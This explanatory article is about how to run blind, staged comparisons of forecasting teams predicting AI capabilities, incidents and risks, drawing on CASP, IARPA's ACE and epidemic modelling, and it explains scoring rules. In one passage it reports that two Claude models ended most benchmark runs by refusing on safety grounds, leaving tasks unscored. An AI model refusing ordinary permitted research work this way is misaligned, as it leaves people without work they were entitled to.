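# Blind comparisons of independent teams forecasting AI capabilities, incidents and risks

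## What is a blind comparison of forecasting teams, and does AI have one?

In a blind comparison of forecasting teams, several teams separately predict the same outcomes before any of them can know the answers, and someone outside the teams scores the predictions to find out whose methods work. Other sciences have long run such comparisons. A well-known example is CASP, a recurring assessment of methods for predicting protein structures. In AI, the outcomes to predict are what AI systems will be able to do (capabilities), how often they will be implicated in harm or near harm (incidents), and how likely they are to cause large-scale damage (risks).

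Suppose a company will release a new AI model in the autumn. Its last three models scored 60, 67 and 74 per cent on a mathematics test. In March, three teams each write down the probability that the new model will reach 80 per cent by 31 December, and hand it to an organiser in a sealed envelope. Team A gives 85 per cent, Team B 60 and Team C 20. These are blind forecasts because the teams fixed them before they could know the answer.

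At the end of the year the organiser decides the true answer by rules that all three teams read in March. Forecasters call this step resolution. The rules have to fix which version of the model counts, who runs the test and with what prompts, because these choices can change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that Meta once submitted to a public leaderboard a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. The review also reports that outsiders' tests often produce substantially lower scores than the developers' own. If the company in the example reports 82 per cent and an outside laboratory measures 77, whether Team A or Team C does best depends on which score the rules count.

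The organiser would also want to compare the teams with a baseline forecast, which comes from a simple rule. The rule "no change" puts the new model at 74 per cent, a fail, while "the trend continues" adds another 7 points and puts it at 81, a pass. If the model passes, Team A has beaten its rivals, but its forecast was little more informative than extending the line through the three earlier scores.

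A pass would not prove Team C wrong either, because events to which a careful forecaster gives 20 per cent should happen one time in five. Only a long series of questions can show whether a team is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Team A is calibrated, about 34 of 40 events that it puts at 85 per cent should happen. The organiser can also combine the three numbers into a single forecast, called an ensemble, and score it alongside the teams. The ensemble depends on which average the organiser uses, since the mean here is 55 per cent and the median is 60.

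### What the word "blind" covers

The sealed envelopes fixed each team's forecast before the outcome and kept the teams from seeing each other's numbers. A careful organiser would also remove the teams' names before anyone judged a disputed result. Each precaution guards against a different error, and a comparison may have one without the others. On a public website where everyone can see the crowd's current forecast, for instance, forecasters are blind only to the outcome.

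Hiding the outcome from forecasters guards against hindsight. People who know an outcome tend to find it predictable, and a modeller who knows it can adjust a model until it gives the right answer. Questions about the future mostly avoid this problem because the outcome isn't known yet. AI is a partial exception, since a new capability exists first inside the company that built it, and an employee may already have seen the result that outsiders are trying to forecast. Tests can leak too. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

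When the events have already happened, the organiser has to keep the forecasters from seeing the results. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. It tested AI agents, which are programs that can search the web, write code and work unsupervised for hours. The agents were given the set-up of an experiment and had up to eight hours to rank candidates, such as different additives in one reaction, by the result each would produce. The measured values were kept in a separate grading container that the agents could not see. For 100 of the 116 tasks, the answers were already in published papers, so the organisers also removed identifying details, audited the agents' web tools and screened what those tools returned for traces of the source study. The other 16 tasks used unpublished experiments,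 which gives stronger protection because no search could find the results.

Teams can also copy one another, so the organiser should hide each team's forecasts from its rivals. If Teams B and C had seen Team A's forecast and moved to 80 per cent, all three would have agreed, but the organiser would have had roughly one team's worth of evidence. Teams are independent if they forecast without seeing one another's work, but they may still share data, methods or assumptions, and then their errors will coincide. In the study by Tu and colleagues, each AI agent worked in its own container, yet the agents' rankings agreed with one another far more (0.52) than with the experiments (0.33), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random rankings average 0. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that language models from different organisations also make highly correlated errors when forecasting,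 so bots built on several models do not bring a tournament as much diversity as several human forecasters do. Both findings concern AI forecasters, but human teams that read the same papers and extend the same charts may also share errors. Agreement between sealed forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than the number of teams suggests.

Hiding the teams' names guards against favouritism by the assessors. Names can do little harm when a test returns a number, but they matter when assessors have to use judgement, as they often do with AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident and finds that they differ: the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged harms and near harms, while the European Union's AI Act largely limits "serious incident" to harm that has occurred.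 An assessor ruling on a borderline event could therefore favour a team if they know its score depends on the ruling. Hiding names reduces that risk, but doesn't help when the assessor has a stake in the answer itself, such as a company ruling on whether its own product caused an incident.

### Why AI forecasts need outside checking

Much of the public argument about AI relies on forecasts that nobody has been able to score. The most prominent are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Sarma and colleagues mainly define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The predicted dates vary widely with the year and the wording of the question. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the median was 2047. For the full automation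 of labour, the 2023 median was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions sound alike. On Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same questions, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a definition less demanding than most.

No forecast of AGI itself had resolved when Sarma and colleagues wrote, because AGI had not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while the reverse is true of superforecasters, people chosen for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for giving one kind of expertise more weight than the other when forecasting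 AGI.

The models behind many of these dates have had little outside testing. According to Sarma and colleagues, influential ones typically come from single teams or individuals. Their main example is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimates when enough computing power will be available to match some anchor, usually an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. Its median date was around 2050. Its input estimates span orders of magnitude, and the answer is highly sensitive to which of them one picks. Critics have examined its central assumptions at length, but Sarma and colleagues find that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of such models, look for coding errors or see how far the answer moves under other assumptions. Weather forecasting and macroeconomics have competing research groups that do this routinely.

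Sarma and colleagues state that their paper is not a systematic review, and that large language models drafted most of its text while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Their verdict that nobody has systematically reproduced these models is therefore an informed reading of a small field, not the result of an exhaustive count. The weaker claim, that reproduction is not a routine part of AI forecasting, is probably true.

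Sarma and colleagues propose permanent institutional support for independent validation. Reviewers would challenge a model's core assumptions, publish analyses of how sensitive its output is to each input, and compare its predictions with outcomes as they become known. Universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships would share the work, and the forecasting institutions would be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Sarma and colleagues also want outsiders to replicate Biological Anchors and similar models, others to build rival models on different structural assumptions, and someone to document where the leading models' assumptions differ. To address the lack of resolved forecasts, they propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy.

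Together, these proposals come close to a blind comparison, but they do not ask rival modelling teams to submit sealed forecasts of the same milestones. Sarma and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90 per cent on a known test next year and badly calibrated on when machines will match people's general abilities. A good record on milestones would therefore not validate a forecast date for AGI. A bad record would still be informative, since there is little reason to trust a model's forecasts for the next twenty years if it is wrong about the next two.

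A second reason to seal forecasts is that agreement between them may not be independent. In their review, Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates as a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models, which they call independent methods, all show it. Yet they also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and they want more varied models to learn whether the convergence reflects "genuine signal or shared blind spots". Although the methods differ, survey respondents and traders can both read the models and look up the markets before giving their own forecasts. Sealing the forecasts would prevent this copying, and scoring them against milestones would begin to expose the blind spots.

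### What exists for AI, and what does not

There appears to be no standing blind comparison for AI risks or incidents, in which several teams seal forecasts of the same risks or incidents round after round and an outside body scores them. A search of research papers and news found none, though it might well have missed an exercise inside a company or a government.

Partial substitutes exist. Tournaments put the same questions to many forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, asked superforecasters and domain experts about AI risks. Expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collect forecasts about AI from specialists, who answer as individuals rather than teams. Open leaderboards such as ForecastBench score people and AI systems on a common scale, but they have yet to target the technical questions that matter most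 for AI risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers could also compare statistical models of incident records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes one such model, which corrects the AI Incident Database's records for late reporting and accounts for how widely people use the systems and how much attention the systems attract.

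Tournaments come nearest to the full design. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The leading entrants are so close that only careful scoring over many questions could separate them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also judges that AI forecasters are now close to skilled humans, though he works with a company that enters an AI forecaster of its own. Neither result is about AI risk. Methods for comparing forecasters exist, but AI risk lacks a set of questions to use them on.

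Such questions are hard to write. Incidents are difficult to count, and Sidhu and colleagues list as unsettled when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Catastrophic risks are harder still. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that an actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records, whereas the disasters that AI risk models describe have not occurred and the near misses are poorly documented. Two models are also hard to compare when one team has drawn a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to combinations of smaller failures, and another has drawn a network of conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues nonetheless expect the field to need several models of the same risk, and they suggest a way to test parts of a model. Experimenters already run trials that measure how much better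 novices perform a task, such as a hacking challenge, with an AI model's help. A risk model includes an estimate of that improvement, which its makers could compare with the trial's result before using the result to update the model. If several teams sealed their estimates before the trial began, the trial would provide a blind comparison for that one component of an AI risk model.

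## How is a blind, staged comparison set up?

A staged comparison runs in set rounds. Usually, each team first forecasts alone, then the teams share their reasoning and each forecasts again. The organiser must write the questions and decide what the teams may know before the first round, and someone must determine the answers after the last. Protein scientists, an American intelligence agency and epidemiologists have each developed part of this procedure.

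### Three precedents

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and entrants try to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, laboratories that have measured a new structure tell the organisers before they publish it. The organisers release only the sequence, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measured one. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* calls the design double blind, because the predictors do not know the structures and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging. Before CASP, developers typically tested their methods on already published structures. Even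 careful developers who test this way risk biasing their predictions towards the known results, according to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*. The 2024 round, CASP16, drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

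IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament called ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation) from 2011 to 2015. It covered geopolitical questions, such as the price of Brent crude oil or changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and combined their judgements by any method they liked. Every day each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The evaluator scored them using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The evaluator also averaged the forecasts of a benchmark group to show what a crowd could do without special methods.

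The Good Judgment Project, the team of Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Over the first two years and more than 200 questions, its best methods beat the control group's average by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The government case study puts the lead over the benchmark at about 70 per cent. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from different periods or benchmark groups. The 40 per cent figure comes from the winners' own article, although someone else did the scoring. It also covers only half of the tournament, which continued without the other four teams after the second year, according to *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues).

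ACE had no separate rounds because the teams could revise every day. The two-round design comes from epidemiology. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments received conflicting advice based on many models. *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management* (Shea, Runge and colleagues, 2020) proposed that modelling groups should work alone, then together, then alone again. The decision-making authority would set the questions, circulate the first results without names and run a structured discussion. Each group would then revise its projections as it saw fit, without being asked to agree with the others.

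A larger team with the same lead author tried this in the summer of 2020, recruiting 16 groups with 17 models (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023, *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*). The groups considered four reopening policies for an imaginary US county of about 100,000 people. For each policy, they projected infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days that workplaces would stay closed.

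### From the questions to the first forecasts

The organiser first writes the questions, and the main danger is writing one that nobody can answer cleanly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about world events, and other agents checked whether each one was ambiguous and whether its answer could be looked up. An expert then settled 100 of them by hand and found that three had no valid answer. A government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two never published the figure. From this sample, the paper estimates that about 4 per cent of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8 per cent historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. An organiser should therefore check that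 each source publishes the number, and name a second source in case it stops.

Questions also have to separate good forecasters from bad ones. When Tu and colleagues built their test of laboratory predictions, they avoided comparisons in which the results simply rose or fell with one quantity, such as a concentration, because a program could score well by extending the trend. They also avoided comparisons with nearly equal results, because the order might only reflect measurement error. Both rules carry over to AI benchmarks. A third precaution is to avoid choosing questions based on how well one contestant does on them. Tu and colleagues judged the difficulty of their public tasks mainly from trial runs of GPT-6 Astra, itself an entrant, though they used no model's scores to choose the experiments for their unpublished tasks.

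Once the questions are ready, the organiser publishes their exact wording with a date, so that no one can reinterpret a question when the results start to come in. The organiser also needs to fix the scoring rule and the baselines in advance, or they could later pick whichever score makes a favoured team look best. Researchers disagree about which score to use. Tetlock and colleagues note that researchers from another ACE programme proposed a different measure as better than the Brier score.

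The next step is to fix an information date, after which teams may not use new data. This stops a team from winning because it submitted a week later and had read more news. ACE achieved this by collecting forecasts daily, so that the evaluator could compare all the teams on the same day. In the epidemic trial, the county's data stopped on 15 May 2020, but the groups could add other data and their second projections were not due until 12 July, 58 days into the six-month projection period. The county was imaginary, so the groups could not look up its results, but they could see how the real epidemic was developing. The organiser of an AI comparison can avoid this problem by starting the forecast period after the last forecasts are in.

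Teams then register. Without a list of entrants, a laboratory could enter under five names and later mention only the best, or withdraw quietly once it was losing. Organizers should also ask at registration what each team will use. In CASP16 the large majority of methods contained some version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction program, so the 110 groups were far from independent. Shea and colleagues had each group fill in a detailed checklist of its model's structure, data and assumptions, which at least makes such overlaps visible.

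Registered teams should also commit to answering every question, so that they can't skip the hard ones. Missing forecasts leave fewer questions on which to compare teams, even when no one is avoiding hard questions. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, two Claude models ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, which left only 28 of the 116 tasks with scores for all thirteen entrants. The organiser therefore needs a rule for missing forecasts and a workload that teams can sustain. Four of the five ACE teams had difficulty finding and keeping enough forecasters, who spent about an hour a week on the task. In the epidemic trial, the median group spent about 64 hours, and one spent 1,000.

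Teams submit their first forecasts sealed, so that they can't copy each other, and in one format, so that the forecasts can be compared. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9, depending on the context. For quantities such as deaths, a single best guess doesn't show how sure the team is. Shea and colleagues asked for 100 quantiles of each quantity. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, so a group whose 90 per cent quantile is 300 deaths sees a 10 per cent chance of more than 300. Groups with very different models could all supply quantiles, and the organisers could average the distributions directly. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams during the pandemic, also relied on a common format.

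### From the exchange of reasons to publication

After the first deadline, the organiser circulates the forecasts and the reasons for them. Teams can then catch errors they could not see alone, such as a misread question or an overlooked data set. Shea and colleagues labelled each projection with a letter known only to the group that had made it, so that participants would not defer to famous names. An independent facilitator ran the discussion, and each group then prepared its second projection alone. If the groups had settled the final numbers in the meeting, the most confident speakers could have decided them, and the record would not have shown the remaining disagreement.

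The next step is to resolve the questions, and resolvers can make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an AI agent resolve each question and used a different model when the copies disagreed, which happened on 131 of the 1,499 questions. The system was wrong on four of the 100 questions that the expert checked. The three copies alone would never have annulled a question, because the underlying model tended to accept search results without checking that the rules allowed the source. Careful resolution by a person took 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, a contest of a hundred questions would take about 22 hours to resolve, so an organiser has little reason to leave the job to software alone.

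Even a laboratory measurement can need correcting, so an organiser needs a way to correct the official answer and a date after which it is final. In CASP16, an assessor compared the predicted and measured structures with the raw experimental maps and suggested possible improvements to the measured structure for three targets.

Someone other than the entrants then calculates the scores, and scores the baselines in the same way. Leaving the baselines out can make a field look better than it is. In one CASP16 category, groups predicted how small drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every participating group. If they had ranked only the participants, readers would not have seen that a publicly available program did better than the winner. CASP also separates calculating the scores from judging the results. *Updates to the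 CASP Infrastructure in 2024* explains that the CASP data centre ran the evaluations that year even in the newer categories, which left the assessors free to analyse the results.

Finally, the organiser publishes everything, including the forecasts that did badly. If the teams decided what to publish, mostly the winners would report. It is harder to decide whether to name the forecasters. For an earlier study of 284 experts, Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, and the ACE case study also found that anonymity made people readier to give forecasts that others could score. But readers need to know who made which forecast to judge whom to trust. A reasonable compromise is to name the teams and let their individual members stay anonymous.

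### Any data, or the same data for everyone?

ACE and CASP let entrants use almost any data and method. The results show whose forecasts to rely on, but not why the winner won. The Good Judgment Project might have won because it recruited better people, trained them better or combined their forecasts better. The contest between the five teams could not separate these explanations. The project could do so only because it also ran experiments inside its own team, assigning its forecasters at random to different conditions. By its own estimate, training improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, working in teams or prediction markets by about another 10, and better statistical methods of combining forecasts by a further 35.

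The alternative is to give every team the same inputs, as in AIMIP, a comparison of AI models that simulate the weather and climate. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, which compared eight models from six groups. Each model could learn only from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2014. It then had to simulate the atmosphere up to 2024 from the same sea temperatures and report the results in a common format. The test period was 2015 to 2024. Some models reproduced the strong warming in the test period and others underestimated it. Nearly all had learned from the same record, so the difference must lie mainly in how the teams designed and trained their models.

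However, the rules on common inputs can decide who does well. The organisers banned carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a model could use it to identify the date and learn when particular events, such as a strong El Niño, took place. One entry, ACE2.1-ERA5, then failed to reproduce the warming trend, although a similar version had managed it in an earlier experiment. Henn and colleagues think the ban is the likely reason. A different model might therefore be best without AIMIP's restrictions. Common inputs also do not identify the exact cause of a difference. When the organisers raised the sea temperatures by two and four degrees, the models diverged widely. One possible cause was how each team had filled in the missing sea temperatures over land, but grouping the models by that choice did not explain the pattern.

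AIMIP was also not blind in the way CASP is. The weather of 2015 to 2024 was public, so the test depended on the teams following the training rule. One entry broke the rule by training on data up to June 2016, 18 months into the test period. Henn and colleagues disclose this and warn that it may have helped the model. Henn also both ran the evaluation and trained one of the models, ACE2.1-ERA5. Its poor result does not suggest favouritism, and anyone can check the published data, but CASP avoids this conflict of interest by using outside assessors.

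An organiser can also get some of both by releasing information in stages. In earlier rounds of CASP, groups predicting a complex of several protein chains were always told how many copies of each chain it contained. In CASP16 the organisers at first withheld this number, a stage that *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls Phase 0. For about 70 per cent of the targets, many groups worked it out anyway. In a later phase, the organisers gave everyone thousands of ready-made candidate structures for many of the targets. These generally did not make predictions more accurate, but they helped some of the less successful groups, which suggests that a lack of computing power had limited those groups.

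Letting teams choose their own data seems the better default for AI forecasts, because most readers will want the best available forecast. Giving all teams the same data would also make their errors more alike. But when teams use different data, the organiser cannot tell whether a team did better because of its method or its sources. To find out, the organiser could ask each team for an extra forecast on a few of the questions, using only a common data pack.

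### Should teams talk between rounds?

The best-supported benefit of discussion is that it removes misreadings. In the epidemic trial, one policy kept workplaces closed for the whole six months, so the number of days closed was 184 by definition. The first-round answers still varied widely, because some groups had counted from the start of the projection and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. After the discussion, every group gave the same answer. Without it, an organiser might have mistaken the confusion over dates for a scientific disagreement. The discussion also exposed a badly chosen threshold in another policy, under which workplaces would reopen once cases fell to 1 per cent of their peak. In several models cases never fell that far, so Shea and colleagues changed the threshold to 5 per cent.

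Discussion may also improve judgement. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues compared ways of working together among more than 2,000 forecasters and found that teams and prediction markets beat averages of individual forecasts. This is good evidence for letting teammates talk to each other, but weaker evidence for discussion between rival teams, who have already talked among themselves and may have less to gain.

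The objection to discussion is that it can spread errors as easily as it removes them. The 2020 proposal itself warns that when modellers share early results freely, poor assumptions spread along with good ones and can produce a premature consensus. Hiding names makes people less likely to defer to a prestigious group, but it doesn't stop them from accepting a false claim that they all find convincing.

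In the earlier example, three teams gave a new model an 85, 60 and 20 per cent chance of passing a mathematics test. One team might then write in its note that the company has trained the model on thousands of similar problems, and all three teams might move to 75 per cent. If the model passes, their average Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.06. If it fails, their average worsens from 0.37 to 0.56. The teams agree more in both cases, so their agreement cannot show whether the note was any good. Judging that requires the outcomes of many questions.

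The organiser should keep and score the forecasts teams make both before and after they discuss them. The first round shows how well each team's method works without help, and how much the teams disagree before they influence each other. The second round is usually the better one to act on, because it contains fewer misunderstandings. Comparing the two scores shows whether discussion helped. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had four stages, also recorded forecasts before and after participants exchanged arguments.

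In the epidemic trial, Shea and colleagues checked the final, combined projection against 84 real counties that had stayed under stay-at-home orders. The projected median was 73 deaths, and the actual median was 48, well within the projected range. This is reassuring for the combined projection, but it does not show whether the second round was more accurate than the first.

Second-round forecasts may be better than first-round ones simply because the teams have read more news. To allow for this, an organiser can choose at random which questions the teams discuss, then ask for second forecasts on all the questions, including those not discussed. Any improvement on the undiscussed questions must come from something other than the discussion. If the organiser changes a question's wording between rounds, as happened with the reopening threshold, the two forecasts answer different questions,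 and the organiser has to leave them out of the comparison.

### An illustrative calendar for one year

The following plan shows how the steps could fit into 2027. It is an invented illustration, with 60 questions on AI capabilities and incidents.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January to 12 February | The organiser drafts the questions. Outside readers try to answer each one as if the year were over, and report anything unclear. |
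| 15 February | The organiser publishes the final questions, the scoring rule and the baselines. |
| 1 March | Registration closes. Teams have declared their data, methods and ties to AI companies. |
| 15 March | First information date. |
| 22 March | Teams send in their sealed first forecasts, with short reasons. |
| 29 March to 9 April | Teams discuss half of the questions, without names. |
| 12 April | Second information date. |
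| 19 April | Teams send in sealed second forecasts on all 60 questions. |
| 1 May to 31 October | The events that the questions ask about happen or fail to happen. |
| 30 November | The organiser saves copies of all the sources. |
| 1 to 14 December | Resolvers settle the answers and hear appeals. |
| 20 December | The organiser publishes all forecasts, answers and scores. |

Forty questions are about capabilities. Thirty are yes-or-no questions, such as "Will any AI model on public sale by 31 October score at least 80 per cent on this mathematics test, as measured by this outside laboratory by 30 November?" The other ten have numerical answers, such as the highest score on a test.

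The remaining twenty questions concern incidents. Ten are about counts, such as how many incidents dated between May and October the AI Incident Database will list on 30 November. Editors of incident databases keep adding and changing old entries, so the resolvers use the copy saved on that day, which will list fewer incidents than occurred. The other ten are about whether a particular public event will happen, such as the European Commission confirming that it has received a report of a serious incident under the AI Act.

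For a yes-or-no question, a team submits one probability. For a numerical question, it submits five quantiles, at the 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent levels. For example, a team might forecast an incident count with the values 110, 150, 180, 220 and 310. This means it thinks the count is equally likely to fall above or below 180 and has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 310. Each answer comes with up to 200 words of reasons, which the organiser withholds until the discussion. If a team leaves a question blank, the organiser enters the baseline forecast for it.

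The organiser randomly selects whole topics for discussion, so that all the questions about one benchmark or database fall into the same half. Otherwise an argument about one question would influence the forecasts on related questions in the other half.

Two resolvers settle every question separately, without seeing the forecasts. Neither works for a team or an AI company. At 13 minutes per question, this would take them 26 hours in total. If they disagree, a panel of three decides, also without seeing the forecasts. Teams have five days to appeal in writing, and the organiser removes their names before passing the appeal to the panel. If both sources for a question have stopped publishing, the panel annuls it. At the rates that Bosse and colleagues report, the organiser should expect the panel to annul between two and five of the 60 questions for this reason. Employees of AI companies may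 enter, but they skip questions about their employer's models.

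## How are the forecasts scored?

Once the resolvers have settled the answers, the organiser gives each forecast a numerical score. The organiser needs a scoring rule that teams cannot exploit and a way to tell whether the gap between two teams' scores reflects skill or luck.

### Why honest forecasts should score best

A scoring rule is proper if a team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

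The most obvious rule fails this test because it rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies the rule to the roll of a fair die. A forecaster who honestly gives a six a 17 per cent chance can expect to score 0.72, but one who says 5 per cent can expect 0.80.

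The Brier score removes this temptation. Its penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose a team believes the probability is q but reports p. It expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q, and of p² with probability 1 − q:

expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The team's report doesn't affect the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the team does best by reporting q. But a small exaggeration raises the expected penalty only slightly. A team that believes the probability is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8 and 0.17 if it reports 0.9.

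Scientists have sometimes ranked forecasts with improper scores. An international project that tests earthquake forecasts against later earthquakes has used a "parimutuel gambling" score, under which forecasters in effect bet against one another. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score is generally improper and that the direction of its bias depends on which forecasts take part. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's influenza forecasting contest long used a score that gave credit for probability placed on or near the actual result. Health officials could interpret this score easily, but it was also improper, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020).

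### Yes-or-no questions

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is also strictly proper:

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

It also works for multiple-choice questions, using the probability given to the correct option. Lower numbers are better under both scores. Suppose three teams give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Team | Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it doesn't |
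|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.511 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.609 | 0.04 | 0.223 |

On a single question, the two scores always rank the teams in the same order, but the log score penalises extreme forecasts more heavily when they turn out wrong. It has no upper limit, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1. If Team A had said 99 per cent and the event had not happened, its Brier score would have been 0.98 and its log score 4.6. At 99.9 per cent, its Brier score would have risen only to 0.998, but its log score would have risen to 6.9.

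This difference can change which of two imperfect forecasters comes out ahead over many questions. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event whose true chance is 10 per cent. A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25 per cent, because zero is closer to 10. Most people would consider the zero forecast worse, since it ruled out something that happens regularly. Under the log score, it would receive an infinite penalty the first time such an event happened. The two scores also differ on less extreme errors. If the true chance is 10 per cent, forecasts of 5 and 15 per cent have the same expected Brier score, but the 5 per cent forecast has a worse expected log score, falling short of the best possible by 0.021, compared with 0.011 for the 15 per cent forecast.

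Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this problem affects every score. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore seems to go too far in concluding that the Brier score cannot be trusted to pick the better forecast. The choice of score depends on which errors matter most. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) favors the log score for decisions about rare, high-impact events, and Metaculus chose log scores for a similar reason. For AI risks, where a forecast of "practically impossible" could do the most harm, the log score seems the better main measure. The Brier score is a useful check because one very bad forecast cannot dominate it.

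An organiser who uses the log score has to decide how to handle forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. The influenza contest capped the penalty, which made the score improper, as Bracher and colleagues note. Under a cap, a forecaster whose penalty would already reach the limit loses nothing by being more extreme. Metaculus instead restricts forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. A team that believes the probability is 0.01 per cent must overstate it, but any team whose belief lies within the range still does best by reporting it. The limits also determine which disagreements the comparison can detect. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) keeps its combined forecasts between 5 and 95 per cent. With those limits, forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent would get identical scores.

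Published Brier scores also come in two versions. One adds the squared gaps for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) reports that tournaments use the doubled version. Both versions give the same ranking, but a 0.2 in the doubled version is a 0.1 in the other.

An average score also combines several things that a reader may want to know separately. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to split it:

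average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Suppose half of the events in a set happen. A team that says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate between events that will happen and those that won't. Its Brier score is 0.25, all of it from the uncertainty of the questions. Another team gives 90 per cent to half the events and 10 per cent to the rest, and leans the right way 80 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.01 for miscalibration, minus 0.09 for discrimination, plus 0.25 for uncertainty, which comes to 0.17. This team is overconfident, but its forecasts are much more useful. The uncertainty term varies between question sets, so an average of 0.17 can be good on one set and poor on another. Scores therefore need to be adjusted for difficulty when teams answered different questions.

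### Numerical questions

When the answer is a number, such as a benchmark result or a count of incidents, a team can spread its probability over many values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the team gave to a result of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual result y is x or less, and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or less?". The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. If a team gives a single number instead of a distribution, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

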